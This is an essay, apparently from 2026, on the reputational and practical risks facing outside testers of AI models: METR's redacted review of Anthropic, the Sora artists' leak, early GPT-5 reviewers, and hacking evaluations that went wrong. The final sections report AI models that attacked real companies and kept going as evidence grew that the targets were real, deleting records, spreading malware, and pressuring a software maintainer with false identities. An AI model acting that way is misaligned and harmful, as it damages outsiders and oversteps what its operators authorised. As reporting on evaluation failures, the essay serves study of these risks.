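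Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help other developers speed up theirs. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing material would have been dangerous to publish.

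An evaluator that signs such a conclusion risks its reputation on evidence it cannot produce later. If the estimate is wrong, METR may be unable to show that it was a reasonable reading of the data. Even if the estimate is right, a sceptic can say that METR repeated what Anthropic wanted people to believe. The problem is worse when the conclusion is about rapid improvement, which alarms people who worry about AI but may please Anthropic's investors and customers.

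METR's terms allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them, and it put both facts at the top of the report. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and quoted Anthropic's reason. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. Readers still cannot check the conclusion, but they know roughly what is missing. A tester under OpenAI's Supplier confidentiality clause could need permission to tell readers even roughly what was left out.

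More access can make this problem worse. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR's three reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team had seen much other confidential data, so its judgement was better informed, but Anthropic also had much more to remove.

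The access also let METR correct something that outsiders could not have spotted. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

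Some readers trusted METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the redactions but accepted the central conclusions, partly because they matched other evidence. He also wrote that the report had led many people to expect faster progress. Brinsa objected that "the public got the verdict without the evidence", criticising the arrangement more than METR's honesty. The redactions therefore put METR's reputation at risk, but there is little evidence so far that they have damaged it.

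### The charge of lending credibility to AI companies

A harsher criticism is that evaluators make companies look accountable when nobody is really holding them to account. Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, makes this criticism of METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges called the idea a "fig leaf". In 2024, artists with early access to OpenAI's video generator Sora made a similar complaint about their own role.

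Gyges first argues that an accounting firm with METR's personal ties to AI companies would have to withdraw from the audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Its reply is a conflict-of-interest policy, published on its website, that commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk of bias, but Gyges's standard would require the evaluator to step aside.

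METR's strongest reply is that it takes no funding from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, and refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept a large amount of free model use for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges responds that these companies sell model use, so METR is accepting something worth millions of dollars, though Gyges does not suspect METR of reselling it.

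METR has to run a model to test it, so free access for a test is no more a payment than showing an auditor the accounts. Free use of models for METR's other research is closer to a subsidy, and METR could lose it if it fell out with a developer. Declining cash therefore removes one reason to please the developer, but the risk of losing that free use remains.

Gyges also traces an indirect financial link between METR and investors in Anthropic. A RAND Corporation programme gave METR $10 million, and the programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Even if it had no such expectation, the link could make it harder for METR to convince a sceptical reader that it is financially independent.

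The objections about size and power are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. These facts undermine Amodei's comparison. They matter less when judging a particular METR report, because a small team without legal powers can still analyse data correctly.

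Gyges praises METR's professionalism and candour but calls it "complicit" for not correcting Amodei's comparison. METR is taking some of the blame for a comparison it did not make. An evaluator in this position can either publicly contradict the chief executive of a company whose cooperation it needs, or stay quiet and appear to agree.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the charge. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and said that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic still gave METR more access in October, so the criticism did not end the relationship. A less established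 evaluator could not count on the same treatment, because Anthropic could replace it more easily.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic depends less on METR's judgement because it has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

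Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Redaction makes tests hard to repeat, because another team cannot rerun an analysis without the data.

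Some evaluators share part of the critics' concern. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was expressing personal views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before the redacted assessment. Cotra thinks outside evaluators could usefully verify companies' commitments, but that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that someone could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Until both exist, Cotra argues, the evidence itself should be open, because nobody can develop good safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

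## Backlash against artists and reviewers with early access

Artists and reviewers answer to an audience, and many earn their living from it, while an evaluator such as METR answers mostly to specialists, who argue about its funding and methods. An artist with early access may anger other artists, who see a colleague helping a company sell a technology that threatens their work. Once the public has tried a model, followers of a reviewer who praised it at launch may think the company bought the praise.

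### The Sora protest

In February 2024, OpenAI demonstrated Sora, which turned written descriptions into short videos. It did not release the tool to the public, but about 300 artists got free access as testers. In July the company published some of the artists' videos, including one by Tammy Lovin that runs just over two minutes, according to Shibu in *Testers Leak OpenAI's New AI Video Generator*. Few other demonstrations were available, so much of what people saw of Sora's abilities came from the artists' films.

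On November 26, 2024, some of the artists put a page on Hugging Face where anyone could make videos with Sora. Elwes, Akten and colleagues explained why in a letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*. OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", they wrote, but they had come to believe it was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists.

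The letter contains two main complaints. The first is that hundreds of artists were finding bugs, giving feedback and making experimental work without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their films screened, but the artists thought this was small compensation compared with the publicity OpenAI received. The second is that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist could share it.

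TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* describes the second complaint as an accusation that OpenAI forced testers to share only positive feedback. The letter more cautiously describes a right of approval and says the programme "appears to be" more about publicity than criticism. It gives no example of a video or comment that OpenAI blocked.

Some early reports also overstated the leak. Artnet News said the artists had leaked Sora's code. Goldman (2024) explains in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the artists shared access to the API, the connection through which outside software uses a model. Nobody obtained the model itself, so OpenAI could end the leak by closing the connection, which it did after about three hours. By then users had made and posted clips of up to ten seconds.

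C21Media's *Sora testers leak text to video platform in protest* says it is unknown how many testers were behind the leak or supported it. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to 'AI Overlords' and Leak OpenAI's Sora Video Generator* says 16 artists wrote the letter, as does Shibu. The letter now carries 17 named entries, one of them a pair of artists, followed by "other anonymous Sora testers". The named signatories make up about 6% of the 300 testers. The rest may have been content, or they may have agreed with the letter but feared losing access or breaking a contract.

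When OpenAI closed the connection, it suspended early access for everyone in the programme, including the artists who had stayed out of the protest. A tester with a half-finished film lost the tool because of something other testers had done.

### OpenAI's reply and the case against the protesters

OpenAI told reporters that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". It said hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development by helping it prioritise features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programmes. Artnet News adds that testers had no duties except to keep details of Sora's development confidential, and that OpenAI had already appointed an artist in residence, Alexander Reben.

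This answers the complaint about unpaid labour fairly well. An artist who could produce nothing all year and still keep free access to an expensive tool doesn't look much like an unpaid employee. But the competition gave artists a reason to work hard with no guarantee of reward, and OpenAI benefited from their combined work, however little any one artist did.

OpenAI's reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about approval. The company said it was trying "to balance creativity with robust safety measures", and it had good reason to check the output of an unfinished video generator, which might produce a convincing fake of a real person. But a company can check for dangerous content without having a veto over ugly or unflattering clips. However OpenAI used its veto, viewers who knew about it could reasonably wonder whether the clips were an artist's honest selection.

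Tim Boucher, who writes about AI and art, mildly sympathised with the protest but thought it naive. Boucher argued that software companies routinely get free work from their users, and that early access for artists is obviously part of publicity. Boucher questioned whether the group had understood the agreement they presumably signed, and asked, "Why sign up then in the first place?" Boucher still wanted companies to pay artists who help build these tools and to listen to their feedback.

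Boucher's question is a fair one to ask of anyone who knew the terms and later objected. It is less fair if OpenAI's invitation stressed testing and partnership and said little about promotion, which is roughly what the letter alleges. An outsider can't tell which happened without seeing the invitation and the agreement. Testers can also agree to bad terms, and they may only learn how a company will use their work once the programme is running.

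Others approved of the leak. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Goldman it was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI began as a company whose research was open to everyone. He said someone who took that original mission seriously would celebrate what the artists had done.

### Standing with other artists

The phrase "art washing" is about reputation, although the protest is often described as a labour dispute. Artists were already angry with AI companies for training models on their work without permission. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* (2024) reports that growing numbers of creators were demanding payment from OpenAI for this. An artist who appears in a Sora showcase gives OpenAI evidence that artists like the tool, which its own engineers can't provide. Given the existing anger, other artists may resent that artist for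 helping OpenAI.

The signatories were in an awkward position because they liked AI as a medium. They wrote that they were not against the technology, and that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they were. They recommended open-source video generators such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1, which artists can use without a company's permission. In effect, they tried to remain AI artists while cutting ties with OpenAI. Protesting in public may have improved their standing with colleagues who distrusted the company, but it also showed other AI companies that they had turned against one that gave them early access.

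None of this shows that fellow artists had shunned the testers. In the letter, the signatories describe a role they found degrading, but they mention no lost friends, commissions or followers. Its best evidence is that at least 16 people objected to being used as publicity and were willing to risk their reputations, and perhaps their future access, to say so.

Little is known about how the protest later affected the artists involved. One member of the group was at first willing to take questions from Artnet News. The group then decided together not to answer any, including whether it was worried about repercussions, and referred the reporter to the letter. A second website, Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction, carries the same letter and signatures, so the signatories have made little effort to hide their involvement.

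Artnet News had also asked whether a public release would settle the complaint that OpenAI was keeping Sora for a chosen few. OpenAI released Sora the next month and launched a second version with its own app in September 2025. In March 2026, it announced that it would shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when OpenAI was short of it and wanted to focus on business products. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) that the Sora team had moved to simulating the physical world for robotics.

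Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, and OpenAI scheduled its API to close on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. It may return if The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* is right. Early-access artists had lent their names to a product that lasted less than a year and a half after its public release. An artist who lost standing with colleagues over Sora did not regain it when OpenAI closed the app, and one who had built a career around the tool had to find another.

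### Experiments on how people judge AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with 4,439 participants in all, that bear on why colleagues might think less of someone who works with AI. In one, participants imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone about it.

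Their fear was justified. When other participants read descriptions of employees, they rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got the same kind of help elsewhere or none at all. In a hiring exercise, participants who didn't use AI themselves tended to avoid candidates who used it regularly, while frequent users preferred them. In a last experiment, the penalty for using AI shrank when it was plainly useful for the job.

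*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found in six experiments with 2,965 participants that people valued pictures less when they were labeled as AI-made. This held even when participants said they couldn't tell the pictures from human work, or believed that a person had made the picture together with an AI.

These people judged AI users, who are only a proxy for testers. Reif and colleagues' participants thought that AI users were avoiding effort. An illustrator who is angry with a Sora tester probably objects instead that the tester is helping a company put illustrators out of work, and may object however hard the tester worked. We also can't tell from a low rating of a stranger in a survey whether a real colleague would end a friendship or cancel a commission. The hiring result is the most useful for testers because it suggests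 that the reputational harm depends heavily on the audience. An illustrator whose followers reject AI may lose much more by testing a new generator than a film-maker whose followers already use AI, who may lose nothing.

### The GPT-5 preview

Reviewers of AI models face less of this hostility because their followers usually like AI or are at least curious about it. Their followers want a verdict they can trust. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, reviewers who had praised it faced a badly disappointed public.

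A couple of weeks before launching its new models, OpenAI invited five software developers to its headquarters: Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang (known online as swyx) and Simon Willison. After the launch, Willison (2025) wrote that they had to sign an NDA and a video release waiver. OpenAI asked them to try the models for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them, and Willison disclosed that this was paid time. OpenAI put the video on YouTube.

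Appearing in a company's promotional video exposes a tester more than being named in a system card does. OpenAI edited the video that showed the developers' faces. Most of Willison's scenes in the final cut were about pelicans, because Willison usually tests a model by asking it to draw one. Viewers of such a video see only the reactions the company selected and cannot know what it left out.

The five varied in their verdicts. Willison's launch-day review called GPT-5 "my new favorite model" but also "not a dramatic departure from what we've had before". Hylak was much more enthusiastic. In Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, he called it "the closest to AGI we've ever been" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most work). He also told readers that he was an early-access partner of OpenAI. Vo's review, *An exclusive inside look at GPT-5*, praised its coding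 and said that its strengths differed from those of earlier models.

Much of the public disliked the model immediately. Quartz reported that on the evening of the launch, traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut their estimate of OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month from 75% to 14% in an hour. Quartz quoted Willison's praise as an example of the early reviews that this reaction overshadowed.

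Many of the complaints were unrelated to what the five developers had tested. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, an older model that some people relied on as a friend or a therapist, and thousands of them wanted it back. Others had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A developer who had spent two hours writing code with GPT-5 could not have told these people whether they would like it. But people who had just lost a favourite chatbot could easily see a video of smiling developers as advertising.

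### Theo Browne and the "shill" charge

Browne, who makes YouTube videos about programming and AI, suffered the clearest backlash. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a blog post written the week after the launch, reports that Browne loved GPT-5, but many people hated it and called him a shill, a promoter who pretends to be independent. According to Birchtree, his follow-up video was close to an apology but stopped short of one, because he said the released GPT-5 was not the same as the version he had tested early. He also denied that taking part in OpenAI's event had affected his opinion, and seemed to conclude that being genuine wasn't worth the abuse.

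Wang, another of the five, confirmed part of this that September in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, mentioning in passing that Browne "changed tune post release".

According to Willison, OpenAI paid the developers for their time, so followers had some reason to suspect them of being shills. There is no evidence that it paid for a favourable verdict, and Browne's change of mind counts against the idea, since someone paid to praise the model would have had a reason to keep praising it. The accusation can still damage a reviewer, because followers deciding whether to trust the next video know that the reviewer was wrong and had dealings with the company, but not whether the first praise was sincere.

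Browne's explanation is plausible, and parts of it have support from people who had no need to defend him. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a set of models, and a router sent each question either to a fast, cheap model or to a slower one that reasoned before answering, as Goldman (2025) describes in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Altman admitted the day after launch that the router had been out of action for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Some of Browne's followers were therefore judging GPT-5 while its router was down.

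Even when the router worked, users could have very different experiences. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access, found that the router judged one difficult request to be easy about two-thirds of the time, and complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got one of the worst AIs available. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a collection of reactions to the launch, Mowshowitz thought that many of the negative reactions might come from people who had used the wrong version. Hylak said there that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was not the same as GPT-5 in the API, and that ChatGPT was "really bad right now".

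Still, none of this proves that OpenAI changed the model between the preview and the launch. The broken router affected ChatGPT, but developers mostly use models through the API and coding tools, where they choose the version themselves. If Browne tested GPT-5 in such a tool and his followers used ChatGPT, both sides could have been right about what they saw even if OpenAI changed nothing. If he meant that GPT-5 had also become worse at coding in the tools he used, the router can't explain it. Some developers did report poor results in those tools, but they had not used the preview version, so they couldn't say whether it had been better.

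Outsiders cannot settle the matter because only OpenAI and its testers have used both versions. OpenAI could say which version it supplied, but a tester under terms like those OpenAI gives some outside assessors would need the company's permission to publish an unreleased version's outputs for comparison.

### Influence without payment

Birchtree accepts that Browne was sincere but argues that someone who already likes a model will probably like it a little more after getting early access and appearing in the company's marketing. The post's author admits to the same weakness, having felt far more excited recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than on an ordinary call at home. The author thinks professional reporters are better than influencers at setting such excitement aside.

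Browne's denial is weak evidence that the event had no influence, because people are poor judges of what has swayed them. But the case for influence is inferred from how such events usually feel. Nobody compared the five developers with similar people who tried the same version at home. The five also reached quite different verdicts after the same event; Willison's was measured, unlike Hylak's.

Companies may also get favorable early reviews without influencing the reviewers, by inviting people who are likely to be pleased. The economist Tyler Cowen also had early access to GPT-5 and praised it, but Mowshowitz points out that Cowen had been just as keen on OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and that what OpenAI was building seemed to suit Cowen's interests. An average user would learn very little from the praise of a panel of such people, even if it was honest.

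The way reviewers test models can also mislead them. One of Browne's tests at the event was a popular coding exercise with a ball and a hexagon. A model can do very well on such an exercise in one attempt and then struggle with a large program over several days. One user quoted by Mowshowitz complained that the more powerful versions of GPT-5 were "overtrained on one shot evals that get the YouTubers impressed". Birchtree concludes that one should never make a very confident statement about a new model in the first few days. Enthusiasm for Grok 4, Elon Musk's model, had faded in the same way a few weeks earlier.

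That advice is hard to follow for someone with early access, whose main advantage is being able to publish on launch day. Wang blames "social media pressure for the loudest most confident takes" for the poor quality of first reactions, both positive and negative. He argues that most critics of GPT-5 had not used it for real work, and that opinion recovered within weeks, as he had expected. In his own test, it solved a problem in his code that had defeated him for months. Wang had taken part in the launch and wanted to defend the model, so his account of the recovery deserves some skepticism. But Mowshowitz, who had no part in the filming, also judged GPT-5 good though not great, which suggests the early praise was closer to exaggeration than to fraud.

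Readers may dismiss even restrained reports from early testers. Shumer, who got access on July 21, wrote that GPT-5 disappointed him at first. On Hacker News, an employee of Charlie Labs, which makes a coding assistant, reported that GPT-5 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Code by a surprising margin on ten real programming problems. Another user asked whether the company had signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise OpenAI, in exchange for early access. If so, the user wrote, "your data point isn't useful", because companies that got worse results could not post them.

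This objection is stronger than the charge of being a shill, because it applies even if every tester is honest. Suppose 20 companies try a model and it works well for ten of them. If the other ten have promised not to criticise it, readers find ten favourable reports and no unfavourable ones. Each report is true, but together they make the model look twice as reliable as it is. A company's right to approve what testers publish, like the one the Sora artists described, could have the same effect even if testers hadn't promised to avoid criticism. The user had no evidence that OpenAI had imposed such a clause on Charlie Labs.

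### Browne's return to early access

The backlash did not end Browne's dealings with OpenAI. In 2026 he had early access to GPT-5.6 and used it for about six weeks on 67 projects, according to *Burning $200K of GPT-5.6 inference across 67 agentic projects*, an unofficial summary of his video about it. This time he told viewers that the video was not a review, which would come later, and that he had recorded it before reading anyone else's opinion. He listed what he had not been able to test, including two other versions of the model and its final speed. He also said the model was weak at designing user interfaces.

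Browne said that OpenAI had not paid for the coverage and that he still paid for his own $200 subscription. But running the model that much would have cost between $180,000 and $240,000. If OpenAI provided that usage for free, viewers might reasonably care more about it than about a fee for two hours of filming.

These precautions address much of what went wrong in 2025. Six weeks of real projects are a better test than an afternoon with a film crew, and viewers who know which versions Browne used are less likely to blame him for how a different one performs. He may have adopted the precautions because of the GPT-5 episode, or because he had more time. He kept his channel and was still invited to test models early, so he seems to have lost some trust and had a bad week or two over the "shill" accusation, but not lost his career. A reviewer with a small following, or an artist whose followers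 already dislike AI, might not recover as easily.

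## Who is blamed when a test harms outsiders

Browne's followers blamed him for praising a model that disappointed them. In the summer of 2026, two testers who measure models' hacking skills faced a more serious charge, because models attacked real people and organisations during their tests. Irregular, a private company, suffered much more damage to its reputation than UK AISI, the British government institute.

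Both were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information by any method. Evaluators often switch off the filters that stop the public product from helping hackers, so the exercise is safe only if the model cannot harm anything real.

### How the models got online

Irregular builds imitation company networks and measures how well unreleased models can break into them. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs and announced $80 million in new funding in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have used its tests.

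In one exercise, a model had to help a malicious employee get a company's confidential data. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a name for the company but didn't notice that a little-known website was using it. The exercise had an internet connection, which Irregular says was unintentional, although the models were told they had no internet access. In a handful of runs, a model targeted the real website instead of the simulated company.

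According to Irregular's estimate, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot, because the records of a hacking test are full of behaviour that looks like an attack.

### Seven weeks of disclosures

The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but nobody noticed any of the incidents until July. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, in a case that involved no external tester. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar cases.

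According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, though it could reach only two of the three. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

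Irregular therefore learned of the problem from a client. It alerted OpenAI on July 29, and a spokesperson later said that it had notified all the relevant labs by the end of the month, as Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports. Each lab then chose when to tell the public:

- Anthropic published its account on July 30.
- OpenAI followed on August 4.
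- Meta confirmed its incident on August 5, after Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, had reported it.
- Google confirmed three incidents on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. They had happened in May.

Irregular said little while its clients were describing its mistake. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the firm had refused to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular published its own account on August 14 and wrote in the opening summary that it had waited for comments from "all relevant customers", but Google stayed silent for another five weeks.

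A truthful answer to Martin would have revealed another client. Irregular's contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether they forbade this. Even if they didn't, a firm that sells confidential testing has a strong reason not to announce an incident before its client does, and Irregular looked evasive partly because it was waiting for Google.

### What happened to the outsiders

The most serious effects that Anthropic reported in July were at a company whose name matched the fictional one. The model took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, a model put malicious software online for about an hour, 15 outside systems ran it, and the model got into a security company's systems as a result.

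OpenAI's model broke into one website, and Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data when OpenAI (2026) published its account. Mann's sources said Meta's model had changed the victim's internal systems. Google's model entered three companies' systems but reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Adding these figures together would not give the number of victims, because Irregular says models from several clients attacked the same website. Irregular has not published a total.

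### How the companies explained it

Meta blamed the tester most directly. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson attributing the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague", so Irregular's name was one of the few facts Meta gave reporters.

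OpenAI also cited a misconfigured test environment, but said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had worked with its partner, Irregular, "on the changes they've now made to their testing processes", which attributed the changes to Irregular.

Anthropic was more generous in July. It attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", thanked Irregular for its help, and said that both sides should have checked the connection and read the records more carefully. It wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

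Whether the error is called a "misunderstanding" or a "misconfiguration" matters to Irregular, because a misunderstanding is shared by two parties. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, leaving it unclear how each side expected the tests, which typically had internet access, to run. Irregular argues that hacking tests sometimes need controlled internet access to be realistic. If some of its exercises were normally online, part of the error may lie in telling the models that they were offline, which was done in a prompt that Anthropic describes as its own. However, Irregular has not used this defence and accepts that the access was unintended.

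Irregular also played down the models' part, writing that the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it, and that the incident revealed nothing "particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model". This was convenient for its clients, who were about to sell those models.

### Anthropic's September revision

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own behaviour). It suggested that its models had acted reasonably because they mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of this defence, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It said that it should not have made "such strong claims" about the models' beliefs on that basis.

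The new evidence came partly from experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had put malicious software online. Researchers edited the evidence in the original record and restarted the model from points in it. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context.

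Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. All three faced the same set-up, so the difference comes from the models, which Anthropic trained. Anthropic warns that models may behave differently on the real internet.

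By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, the model that deleted records, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Better instructions might therefore have prevented some of the damage, since none of the prompts had stated which systems were off limits.

The revision helped Irregular by moving attention to the models. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) led with Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5's recklessness. But the revision also disclosed the January incident, which Anthropic's first search had missed. It happened in another exercise the same partner had built, so the problem had existed for about six months before anyone found it. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents,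 and it now sets requirements for partners who run unreleased models without hacking safeguards.

Anthropic's September account deserves more trust than its July one, because it is based on much more work and reflects worse on Anthropic's own product. Later in September, Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single faulty test environment "is a story about supplier management", and that a model attacking aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing as asked. Anthropic's September account weakens this argument, because the faulty environment explains how the models reached real systems but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs that those systems were real became stronger.

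### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI deliberately gave its models internet access so they could download the tools a human attacker would use. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran one exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

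Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, so it had gone unnoticed for up to three days. UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident on August 3 and published its report the next day.

UK AISI accepted a good deal of responsibility. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. The models had no instructions about how they could use the internet, and the exercise had no live monitoring. UK AISI had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It planned an independent review by METR, as did Anthropic for the incidents in Irregular's tests.

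AISI then stopped its highest-risk hacking evaluations. On October 1, 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of its work.

### A government body and a private firm in the press

Some headlines about UK AISI blamed the models. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* presented the institute as the source of the news, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* named only the model and its maker. Neither headline suggested that the institute had made mistakes of its own.

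Irregular was the subject of several headlines, including Martin's and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*. Ofonagoro (2026) referred to the firm without naming it in the title *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Kerns, whose headline was about Gemini, wrote that "the details point to human error on this one".

UK AISI may have benefited from being a public body with no product to sell, but a handful of headlines is too little evidence to tell how much. The cases also differed in ways that would matter for any tester. Irregular's tests led to real intrusions on outsiders, which a client discovered, whereas UK AISI detected its own incident and published a detailed report before anyone else could tell the story. UK AISI could also say that it had allowed internet access deliberately, which was risky but sounds more competent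 than leaving a connection open by accident.

Both testers argued that such incidents show why testing is necessary. UK AISI called the models' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Irregular wrote that the problems its evaluations had exposed showed "the need for rigorous testing". UK AISI's argument was more convincing because it had itself caught the behaviour.

The press and members of Congress also criticized the labs. TechSpot complained in the full headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google had kept quiet for months. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta arguing that "misconfigurations" with testing partners were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". In September, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) told Anthropic that its answers about the incidents were insufficient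 and that it had failed to release the logs. Both offices expected the lab to explain itself, even where a contractor had built the test.

### What the affair cost Irregular

Security specialists criticized Irregular's account of August 14. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found "a lot of marketing spin" in the account. Zack Korman, who runs a security company, called it "full of excuses". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec was puzzled that Irregular presented monitoring its tests as an unsolved problem, since "this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

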